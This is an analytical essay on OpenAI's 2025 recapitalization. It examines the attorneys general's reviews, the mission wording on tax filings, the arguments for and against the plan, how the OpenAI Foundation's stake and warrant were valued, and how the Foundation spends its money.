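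The dates do not show why OpenAI reversed course. It did so 18 days after the open letter and 26 days after the petition, which suggests a response to public pressure, but by then it had been talking privately with Delaware for nearly seven months, so the change may already have been under way. The civic leaders are the least convincing cause. OpenAI had named the members of an advisory commission, including the farmworkers' leader Dolores Huerta, only on 15 April, and their job was to advise on the nonprofit's charitable programmes, not on who should control the company.

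The attorneys general probably mattered most because, unlike Musk, they could sue on the charity's behalf without having to prove standing. Whitmer's account fits this, since it describes campaigners strengthening the attorneys general's resolve. Both officials are elected, and a letter from Nobel laureates and former employees made it politically easier for them to refuse the first plan.

The concession may also have been smaller than it appeared. OpenAI told Bonta in its letter that many potential investors had stayed away because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". *Not for Private Gain* had already pointed out that OpenAI never explained why offering ordinary shares required ending nonprofit control. The May plan gave investors those shares and removed the caps on their profits. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article by a journalist critical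 of the restructuring, argued that the final plan largely delivered what OpenAI had wanted from the first one. SoftBank later approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. If investors cared more about the caps than about who appointed the directors, OpenAI could give the attorneys general the control they insisted on and still raise the money.

### Outside advisers and a second state

After the reversal, the offices still had to judge whether the nonprofit would receive a fair share of the new company. In late May 2025, Jennings was looking for an investment bank to value OpenAI's assets independently, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The review was then more than seven months old. Delaware hired Moelis & Company and outside lawyers.

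Few charity lawyers can value a fast-growing AI company. Without its own bank, Delaware would have had to accept figures from advisers whom OpenAI was paying. An independent bank can ask for the models behind those figures, test their assumptions and run them again with different growth rates, but it still needs the company's accounts and forecasts.

The joint review combined California's broad statute for compelling evidence with Delaware's position as the state most closely connected to the law that governs the nonprofit's directors. It also made it harder for OpenAI to win over one office and then use that agreement to pressure the other. But neither office could safely finish until both were satisfied, because a promise from one would not have stopped the other from suing.

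### Safety enters the review

By September the two offices were examining OpenAI's products as well as its structure. After meeting OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, Bonta and Jennings sent a joint letter about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They cited the suicide of a young Californian after long interactions with the chatbot, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

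Both officials connected these deaths to charity law by arguing that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. Any state can investigate a company for harming consumers, but Jennings and Bonta could also ask whether the charity controlling the company was carrying out its purpose, at a time when the company needed them to agree not to sue. On 27 October, the day before the deal closed, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental-health crisis. It also promised California that it would continue to reduce risks to teenagers. The letter probably contributed to both, but OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from the Californian's parents.

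The evidence behind the letter had come from news reports and that lawsuit. The public learned the most alarming facts about the AI company's product from grieving families, nearly a year into the confidential review of the company.

### The final weeks

OpenAI's formal notice of 10 and 13 October contained little that Bonta's office had not already been negotiating over, but it fixed the terms of the deal that OpenAI was asking the office to accept.

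The Wall Street Journal reported that Bonta was prepared to sue, according to Asianet Newsable. The newspaper also described a call in which Altman told Bonta that OpenAI wanted to stay in California and would not leave or sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan. Obsolete noted that OpenAI executives had earlier told the Journal that the company might leave. OpenAI had spent months stressing its importance to the state's economy, and this argument appears in the opening recitals of the final agreement, which mention thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California. These considerations might affect how an elected official weighs the risk of a lawsuit, but they have no bearing on whether a restructuring serves a charity whose beneficiaries are all of humanity.

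California signed the memorandum on 27 October, and the deal closed the next day. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called it "a hastily arranged deal", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That description fits poorly with a review that lasted more than a year, but the last stage did move quickly, and outsiders had no chance to comment on the final terms before they took effect.

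### What a review can miss

In the California memorandum, Bonta's office states that it is "expressly and solely relying" on information OpenAI supplied, including OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. The state's promise not to object depends on that information being complete, which gives OpenAI a good reason to be truthful. But the office can act on an omission only if it finds out about it, most likely from an employee, a journalist or evidence in another lawsuit.

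Secrecy makes such discoveries less likely. Bonta's office would not say whether OpenAI had met the January deadline, citing the need to protect the integrity of its investigation. A company may be more willing to hand over trade secrets if the review is confidential, and confidentiality can keep witnesses from adjusting their stories. But it also prevents knowledgeable outsiders from correcting mistakes. OpenAI's letter of 15 May 2025 to Bonta became public only when a journalist reported on it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

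That letter includes the kind of claim that outsiders could usefully have corrected. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "factual misconceptions" for saying that it proposed to remove the nonprofit's control. That was OpenAI's published plan when the petitioners wrote in April, and OpenAI abandoned it ten days before replying. Bonta's staff would have known the order of events, but they might not have spotted a similarly misleading claim about the company's technology or finances.

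Charity regulation is usually a small part of an attorney general's office, which also has to prosecute crimes, protect consumers and defend the state in court. Axios noted that Delaware in particular has a reputation for leaving nonprofits alone. Lawyers from two leading firms, Jenner & Block and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, signed OpenAI's letter to Bonta. Delaware narrowed the gap in resources by hiring its own lawyers and bankers, but an office can do that only if it has the money and has noticed the deal.

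OpenAI's nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company. The notice must include all the material facts and does not count as filed until it is complete. The nonprofit must also reimburse the state's reasonable costs for outside experts, but only for reviews of these changes. California must pay for its everyday supervision of OpenAI from its own budget.

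## Testing the plan against the charitable purpose

Once a reviewer has the facts, the central legal question is whether the change serves the purpose in the charity's certificate or only its business's need for capital. The two are hard to separate for OpenAI, which argued that it had to work at the frontier of AI to shape the technology. That work costs billions of dollars. But a company that only wanted to grow could give the same reason for raising money. A reviewer therefore has to consider what the charity would give up in exchange for the capital, and whether the trade would advance its purpose.

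### The legal tests

The main test is whether the plan is faithful to the charity's stated purpose. Courts in Delaware and California read a certificate of incorporation much as they read a contract. Delaware judges apply the plain meaning and turn to other evidence, such as the founders' statements, only if the words are ambiguous. California judges consider that evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. A plan that clearly threatens the purpose fails this test under *Oberly v. Kirby*. Not for Private Gain cited a footnote in which the court wrote that even approval by disinterested directors cannot save such a plan.

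A reviewer can also examine the directors' loyalty and care by checking whether anyone who stood to gain took part in the decision and whether the board studied the alternatives. The answers largely determine how closely a Delaware court will review the deal.

A plan must also respect restrictions on donated assets, even if the charity finds another good use for the money. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a California appeal court considered a charity that had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics. The court held that the charity existed to run a hospital. "The issue is not the desirability of the new use", it wrote, in a passage that Not for Private Gain quoted to the attorneys general. OpenAI said nobody had diverted its charitable assets, which consisted mainly of its stakes in the for-profit arm. It also said the nonprofit had received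 fair value, based on an independent valuation, for what it transferred in 2019.

Finally, a court can modify a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impracticable. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible", because the new purpose has to stay close to the old one. OpenAI did not rely on this doctrine and would have had trouble doing so, since it was telling Bonta's office how much progress it had made towards its mission. Its difficulty was paying for the work under one particular corporate structure, which a charity can change without changing its purpose.

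All these tests are easier to apply to a narrow purpose than to a broad one. It is easy to tell whether a charity has stopped running a hospital, but reasonable directors could disagree about whether a new share structure makes AGI more likely to benefit humanity, because that is a forecast.

### Which words state the purpose

Critics say OpenAI took safety out of its mission during the restructuring, while the agreements with the attorneys general describe the mission as unchanged. The two claims are based on different documents.

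The critics rely on Form 990, the public tax return on which American charities describe their mission each year. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed about three weeks after the recapitalization closed, the mission is a single sentence without the word "safely". Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and linked it to the company's growing focus on profit. The OpenAI Report Card, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, lists the change as "Removed safety from its mission".

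The word "safely" appeared only on OpenAI's forms for 2022 and 2023, though earlier forms did mention "safe" technology. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows this by collecting the wording from each year's form. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing.

| Document | How OpenAI described its aim |
|---|---|
| Tax form for 2016 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole; help the world build safe AI technology |
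| Certificate, as amended in April 2020 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Tax form for 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology |
| Tax forms for 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity |
| Tax form for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI's legal purpose appears to be unchanged. Its certificate of incorporation states that purpose, and a tax form cannot amend it. The 2024 form omits the word "safely", to which critics object, but it repeats the certificate's central phrase, which predates OpenAI's use of that word. The California Attorney General's memorandum also keeps the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". OpenAI did report significant changes to its governing documents on the 2024 form, but its change of name would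 have counted as such a change.

The attorneys general also treated safety as a requirement. The Delaware Department of Justice's description of the mission included the phrase "through the safe development and distribution of such technology", and it would be hard to argue that dangerous AGI benefits everyone. Elsewhere on the 2024 form, OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity". The deletion is weak evidence of a changed purpose, though it may reflect what OpenAI wanted to emphasise. It could also matter to the tax authorities, because Willison notes that they can use the statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission.

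OpenAI made two other deletions that bear more directly on the restructuring. It removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which it had given the tax authorities from 2016 to 2023, and the word "build", which it had used to describe its mission since the 2021 form. Without "build", the tax form commits OpenAI only to an outcome, as the certificate does. This helps OpenAI's critics, who mainly argued that building AGI and making sure it benefits humanity are different things.

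### The case against the plan

Not for Private Gain told the attorneys general in April 2025 that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." The group relied on the certificate's words and on a 2019 interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. It treated building AGI as OpenAI's chosen strategy for pursuing its charitable purpose, which OpenAI would have to drop if the strategy conflicted with that purpose.

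Not for Private Gain next used OpenAI's own words to show that the company's safeguards protected its charitable purpose. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission. He listed nonprofit control, directors' duty to the mission, a mostly independent board, limits on investors' profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The December 2024 plan would have removed or endangered all of these. The letter asked the attorneys general to find out what had changed since Altman's testimony that made these safeguards obstacles.

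The group also argued that no price could make up for losing control, because the nonprofit could not buy the same influence over AGI anywhere else. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. It also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. As the group read the case, the court found that even a premium for control would not have been enough. The ruling shows judges treating control of a company as something a charity may be unable to replace with money, though it would not bind a court in Delaware or California.

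After OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, Not for Private Gain (2025) wrote again on 12 May to argue that choosing the new company's directors would not be enough. The directors would owe the usual balancing duty no matter who appointed them. If the nonprofit fired a director for putting profit first, the replacement would face the same circumstances under the same law and might feel bound to make the same choice.

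The group proposed writing a primary duty to the mission into the new company's certificate. It also wanted the nonprofit to keep at least the powers it had held over the old for-profit arm, or else an equally strong and independent way to enforce the duty.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI gave its defence three days later in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). It was answering the separate coalition that had petitioned Bonta in April and raised many of the same objections as Not for Private Gain.

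OpenAI's defence began with its need for capital. It said that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Among its competitors, Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it could not keep up, AGI might end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission. It also said that its structure was already putting investors off, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to it.

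OpenAI also argued that a richer nonprofit would serve the mission better. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interests for a large stake in the new company and have access to the company's technology and staff. It could then do more in health, education, public services and science. OpenAI compared the arrangement to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that develops the Firefox browser.

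### How well the arguments hold up

OpenAI is right that donations could not pay for frontier AI. Google alone planned to spend more than 500 times as much in one year as the nonprofit had ever raised from donors.

It is less clear that the mission requires OpenAI to be one of the companies at the frontier. In its letter, OpenAI sometimes described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and sometimes as developing AGI that does. Almost anything that keeps OpenAI in business would serve a mission to develop AGI. But if the mission is to ensure that humanity benefits, OpenAI has to show that humanity is better off with OpenAI competing than with OpenAI helping another developer. OpenAI's Charter partly supports the company, since it treats policy work and safety advocacy alone as insufficient, but it also describes circumstances in which OpenAI should stop competing.

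Not for Private Gain questioned whether humanity would be better off if OpenAI won the AI race. It cited reports that OpenAI had cut back safety testing, failed to give a safety team the computing power it had promised, and privately lobbied against regulation it supported in public. If the worry was that a Chinese company would win, it argued, OpenAI could help another American developer or the government. In the group's view, OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove.

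This evidence also poses a problem for the critics, because all of it dates from when the nonprofit had full control. They anticipated the objection and answered that the attorneys general should enforce the existing duty rather than let OpenAI discard it. That is a fair legal answer, but neither office had taken OpenAI to court in the years when the duty was strongest.

OpenAI's evidence about investors is mixed. Obsolete pointed out that Bloomberg had reported more demand than OpenAI could accept in its October 2024 funding round. Some investors may still have stayed away, and the conditions others attached are better evidence that the structure was a problem. But these conditions show that OpenAI needed a simpler share structure, not that it needed to weaken its mission. When OpenAI decided to keep nonprofit control after all, the finance chief of SoftBank, one of its largest investors,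 said that "nothing has really changed".

The weakest part of OpenAI's case concerns the duties of the new company's directors. OpenAI told Bonta that the company would pursue the mission under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", but acknowledged in the next sentence that the directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. OpenAI presented this as accountability to investors. However, the nonprofit's board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. A balancing duty matters only when those interests conflict with the mission, which is when a charity most needs the mission to come first. OpenAI says on its website that the new structure ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together", which does not address cases where they conflict.

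OpenAI compared itself with xAI and noted that xAI was a public benefit corporation but had no charitable mission. By the same reasoning, that legal form alone does not make OpenAI a guardian of the public interest. The assurance has to come from the nonprofit's powers and any extra duties in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The argument about a richer nonprofit is only partly convincing. Exchanging one stake for another can make the nonprofit's wealth easier to spend, but does not by itself increase it. Under the reasoning in *Queen of Angels*, the wealth counts only if the nonprofit spends it on its purpose. Giving people free access to AI could qualify, because the purpose is to spread the benefits of AGI. General grants for health care or education would be harder to justify. The $25 billion programme OpenAI announced with the final deal covers curing diseases and "AI resilience",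 meaning protection against the technology's risks, and the resilience work fits the purpose more closely.

The critics also overreached when Not for Private Gain wrote that any restructuring that demotes the mission "cannot possibly advance" it. A charity with perfect safeguards but no money to develop AI might have little influence over AGI, so a board could reasonably give up some protection to keep its influence. The group's April letter contains a better test. It accepted that a stronger competitive position might indirectly help the mission, and said that any change should address a real problem without sacrificing core principles.

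The December 2024 plan does badly on that test, since OpenAI never showed that it had to end nonprofit control to raise money. The final deal would have been harder to challenge in court, even if another deal would have served the charitable purpose better. Its ordinary shares could plausibly help OpenAI raise money, the nonprofit kept important powers, and Delaware judges are reluctant to second-guess a charity's valid decisions.

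### What OpenAI kept and what it gave up

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Its comparison includes three safeguards that bear directly on the charitable purpose.

| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
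|---|---|---|---|
| Mission takes priority over profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Yes, in the Charter | Not mentioned | OpenAI Group adopts the Charter, but the promise is not in its certificate |

The attorneys general restored the mission's priority in decisions where a mistake could be most dangerous, but *Not for Private Gain* criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions, such as lobbying. A company's commercial interest in weak regulation could easily conflict with the public's interest.

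The nonprofit's largest loss was its right to govern AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had no contractual rights to them. If OpenAI had built AGI, the nonprofit could have offered subsidised access, handed control to a public body, or decided not to sell the technology at all. Since the recapitalization, its influence has come from appointing the company's directors and its power over safety decisions. It can stop a dangerous release, but it has no separate right to decide who gets a safe AGI and on what terms.

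That decision is central to the purpose of benefiting all of humanity. Even a perfectly safe system could enrich mainly the company's stockholders. Yet Jennings's stated aims in the review were to put the "public safety mission" first, keep the nonprofit in control, and secure fair treatment for it, including access to the technology. None of these required the nonprofit to govern AGI itself. Not for Private Gain was disappointed but recognised that a right to govern AGI might be hard to combine with OpenAI's plans to list its shares. Those plans may explain why OpenAI wanted to give up the right, but they do not show that the charitable purpose gained anything in return.

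The promise to assist a safer project remains in a weaker form. In its Charter, OpenAI says it worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety. It commits to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to the Financial Times.

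It is uncertain how firmly the Charter binds OpenAI Group. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. In the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company agrees to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use", but the memorandum does not list a change to the Charter among the events that require 21 days' notice. The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned" rival that is close to building AGI and start assisting it. Not for Private Gain said that this promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally. The group also asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise, since someone would have to decide which rivals are value-aligned and when one is close to AGI.

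Keeping the Charter's promise to stop competing could cost stockholders much of the company's value. If the decision counts as a safety issue, OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore those losses. Otherwise they would have to weigh the losses against the mission, and could decide to keep competing. The Foundation has a good argument that the decision is a safety issue, because the Charter says the promise is meant to leave time for safety precautions.

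## Pricing what the charity gives up

A restructuring can serve a charity's purpose and still give the charity less than its assets are worth. At OpenAI, the difference would have gone to the investors, Microsoft and the employees who held the rest of the company. A reviewer therefore has to value both what the charity gives up and what it receives. This was unusually hard at OpenAI because much of what the nonprofit owned would be worth nothing unless the company became enormously profitable.

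### How a reviewer tests the price

The usual measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. Recent sales of similar assets are the best evidence. Without them, an adviser forecasts how much money the asset will bring in, then marks down distant or uncertain payments. The reviewer also looks at how the charity bargained, because a board that had its own advisers and considered other offers is more likely to have got a good price. The fairness test in *Oberly v. Kirby* covers this process as well as the price.

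Delaware had little experience to draw on. Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that state intervention of this kind "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Appraisers can value a hospital from its buildings, patients, past income and the sale prices of similar hospitals, but much of OpenAI's value depended on technology it had not yet built.

A reviewer also has to check contracts signed alongside the share deal, since a stockholder can gain from those too. When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, one of its largest stockholders (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI needs computing power, so the purchase may have been a good one. But if it overpaid, Microsoft would gain at the expense of every other stockholder, including the charity.

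### What the nonprofit owned

Before the deal, the nonprofit controlled the business, held a small share of its equity, and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI never disclosed the size of the equity share. Not for Private Gain cited a November 2023 Reuters report that put it at about 2%. OpenAI told Bonta's office that the nonprofit had received a capped stake in 2019 in return for the assets it transferred, and that its right to the remaining profits was in addition to that stake.

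A profit cap limits the total amount an investor can receive. In 2019 OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples for later ones. Under the original cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's claim was therefore worth little if OpenAI became an ordinary success and a vast amount if it came to dominate the economy. OpenAI had promoted the caps as a way to ensure that any outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity. In a report on the first year under the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that the caps also limited how much power investors could gain if OpenAI grew exceptionally powerful. A valuation of the nonprofit's assets would leave out this benefit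 because it belonged to the public.

One reason to value the claim cautiously was that OpenAI had told investors it could put all of its cash back into research and owed them no profit. If the company never paid out enough to reach the caps, the nonprofit's right to the excess would produce nothing. However, the nonprofit's own board controlled the company that would decide how much to pay out.

### An illustrative comparison

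OpenAI has not disclosed the total of all the caps, so the figures below assume a total of $1 trillion for illustration. The nonprofit receives everything above that amount under the old structure and 26% of everything under the new one.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Old claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
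| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two claims are worth the same when the total minus $1 trillion equals 26% of the total, which happens at about $1.35 trillion. The charity gains from exchanging its claim for ordinary shares if the total is below that point and loses if it is above. With a different cap, the break-even point would still be about 1.35 times the cap.

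Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely the very large outcomes are. Suppose OpenAI will eventually pay out either $500 billion or $5 trillion. The old claim is worth more on average only if the chance of the larger outcome is above about 4.6%. No investment bank can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance of something that has never happened. It would also have been awkward for OpenAI to argue that such outcomes were too remote to matter while it was raising money to build AGI.

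The illustration leaves out several things:

- **The old 2%.** If this was a 2% share of the capped payments, it would have added up to $20 billion to the old claim and lowered the break-even point to about $1.32 trillion.
- **Time.** The nonprofit would have waited for its excess profits until the investors had reached their caps, perhaps decades later. It can sell ordinary shares much sooner.
- **Risk.** A charity may reasonably prefer a dependable sum to a small chance of a gigantic one, even if the two are worth the same on average.
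- **The warrant.** The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the company does extremely well.
- **Dilution.** New share issues reduce the Foundation's 26%. But new investors under the old structure would have brought new caps, so the nonprofit would have had to wait for even larger profits.

Not for Private Gain sensibly proposed comparing the new stake and warrant with the expected value of the old stake and the above-cap profits, using the financial projections OpenAI had given its investors. The group thought it unlikely that the new package would be worth as much as the old one. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the caps or the full terms of the warrant, though the attorneys general could have asked for both.

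### From $30 billion to $130 billion

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a stake worth about $30 billion for the nonprofit. That was about 19% of the company's most recent valuation, $157 billion, and about 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money. Under the plan at that time, the nonprofit would also have lost control of the company.

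The following month, Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the reported figure. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* used the bid to argue that the state needed a proper valuation of the charity's assets. OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" by a competitor and said that even a genuine bid would have been irrelevant because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control.

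Musk's bid is poor evidence of an exact price. He owned a rival company that stood to gain from disrupting OpenAI, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped its plan to become a for-profit. But OpenAI was still proposing to end the nonprofit's control when he made the bid, and buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. A reviewer would have had good reason to ask whether the $30 billion figure included anything for control. OpenAI's argument became much stronger in May, when it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

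By September, the proposed stake had grown to more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). At closing in October, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. The rising valuation explains only part of the increase, because the charity also received a larger percentage than the 9% to 19% OpenAI had reportedly discussed in January. At the October valuation of roughly $500 billion, that earlier range would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion. The charity also kept control of the company.

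It is unclear who deserves the credit. Musk's bid, the two reviews and the public campaign all happened between the first figure and the last. The Delaware Department of Justice does not mention the stake's size in its list of the commitments Jennings secured.

Some critics objected to more than the amount. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI's combined enterprise had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. If that is right, giving the charity more shares in the same enterprise would not solve the problem.

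### The warrant

A warrant is a right to buy shares in the future at a set price. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives.

Suppose the shares start at $100 and the warrant lets the Foundation buy 100 shares at $1,000 each. If the shares are worth $900 at the end, the warrant is worthless. At $1,250, the Foundation gains $250 on each of the 100 shares, or $25,000 in total, which it could take as 20 shares. At $2,000, it gains $100,000, or 50 shares. OpenAI has not said how many shares the real warrant covers.

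The warrant partly replaces the right to above-cap profits, since both pay out only if OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 price would value the company at about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares by then. In the illustration above, the charity was $2.7 trillion worse off under the new structure when payouts reached $5 trillion. The warrant would have to be very large to make up that loss.

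Not for Private Gain also argued that the warrant could lead the charity's directors to favor speed when the public would benefit from caution. These directors decide whether a model is safe to release, and their charity will gain a great deal if the share price rises fast enough.

How serious this is depends partly on when the share price is measured. Not for Private Gain described the trigger as a tenfold rise within 15 years, which suggests that the Foundation could benefit from reaching the target early. OpenAI's description uses the price at the end of the period, in 2040. In that case, delaying a model by a few months should make little difference to the warrant, and a disaster caused by a hasty release could make it worthless. The directors might still fear that a cautious company would fall permanently behind its competitors. The Foundation's ordinary shares give them a similar reason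 to worry, but unlike the warrant, those shares would still be worth something if the company grew only fivefold.

### What the fairness finding means

OpenAI assured California that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Investment banks use similar language in a fairness opinion, a letter advising a board that a price falls within a reasonable range. The range can be wide, so a price can be fair in this sense even if the charity could have bargained for much more.

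The California Attorney General relied on OpenAI's statement and published no finding of his own. Moelis analysed the transaction for Delaware, but Delaware's announcement gives neither the bank's figures nor its conclusion. OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. These are signs of a reasonable process, and a better one than the Kirby charity followed, but they do not let the public check the price.

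The California memorandum also does not mention the 26% stake or promise to protect it from dilution. It does require the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This access could be worth a lot to a charity concerned with AI, since computing power and expert staff are expensive, but its value depends on how much the nonprofit asks for.

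### What the stake is worth now

Estimates of the Foundation's wealth differ because they use different dates and count different assets. On 1 December 2026 The New York Times reported, based on a tax filing, that the Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025. As quoted by Slashdot, the total consisted of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The rights appear to be the warrant. If so, the filing is the first public indication of the warrant's value, though not of its terms.

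The estimates near $200 billion use a later valuation and cover only the equity. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the Foundation had kept its full 26%, its shares would have been worth $221.5 billion. But issuing new shares reduces the percentage each existing holder owns. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of the new money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

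| Date | Share of the company | Value of equity | Value of share rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | About $130 billion | Not disclosed |
| 31 December 2025 | About 26% | $140.2 billion | $26.8 billion |
| March 2026 | About 22.3%, if all new money bought new shares | About $190 billion | Not included |

The Foundation's equity gained roughly $50 billion in the first months of 2026, even as its percentage fell. Dilution is not necessarily a loss, since the company receives money for the new shares, but it reduces what the charity would gain from extraordinary success. If the company eventually paid out $5 trillion, a 22.3% share would bring in about $1.1 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion before the dilution. A stock-market listing would probably dilute the stake further, but it would not by itself affect the Foundation's right to appoint the directors, which comes from the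 Class N stock.

### The Blue Cross precedent

Critics of OpenAI's plan often compared it with the conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold some of the shares to the public. State regulators eventually pressed Blue Cross to give the public the value of its charitable assets. In 1996 about $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

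The OpenAI Foundation received a stake worth more than 40 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. But the comparison is little help in judging whether the price was fair. Blue Cross had owned its business outright, so regulators did not have to divide future profits between a charity and investors whose profit caps were secret. Regulators also had more power over Blue Cross than over OpenAI, because the state agency that licensed health plans handled the case.

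Blue Cross is a better precedent for who should hold the money. The new foundations were separate from the company and could make grants without considering its interests. The petitioners asked Bonta to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to groups "fully independent of OpenAI". Instead, the wealth stayed with the charity that controls the company, almost all of it in the company's shares. This protects the charity's influence over AI, a kind of influence the Blue Cross foundations never had over health insurance. But a fall in OpenAI's share price would hurt the Foundation's grantmaking just when its directors might need to put safety ahead of profit.

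OpenAI did seek advice from people who knew this history. Its advisory commission included Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment.

### Tax status and spending

The public benefits from the OpenAI Foundation's wealth only when the Foundation uses it. Federal law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so this minimum doesn't apply. A charity counts as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, usually by receiving enough support from the public or by doing certain kinds of work, such as running a hospital.

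The OpenAI Foundation's status as a public charity also protects its control of the company. A private foundation and its insiders together can generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock. The Kirby charity had to sell shares because of this limit. If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, it could face pressure to sell shares as well as a duty to spend more.

The petitioners argued that the nonprofit was violating the conditions of its tax exemption by enriching private people. OpenAI replied that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that also benefits employees and investors, as long as the charity stays in control. Bonta's office had earlier turned down Musk's request to sue in the state's name, saying that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

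The Foundation's grants have grown quickly from a very low level. OpenAI reported about $2.6 million in grants on its tax return for 2023, and the nonprofit gave $7.5 million the year before the recapitalization, according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

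A 5% payout on $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year, more than eight times the planned spending. The Foundation has not given a timeline for spending the $25 billion it pledged when the deal closed. Spending that amount would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, or about three years at the 5% private-foundation rate.

The Foundation has good reasons to start slowly. It began 2025 with little cash and made its first full-time hires in March 2026. To spend $8 billion a year, it would have to sell shares in a company that is not yet listed, and it would have missed any later rise in the price of shares it sold early in 2026. If it gave away billions of dollars before hiring people to choose the projects, it would probably waste much of the money.

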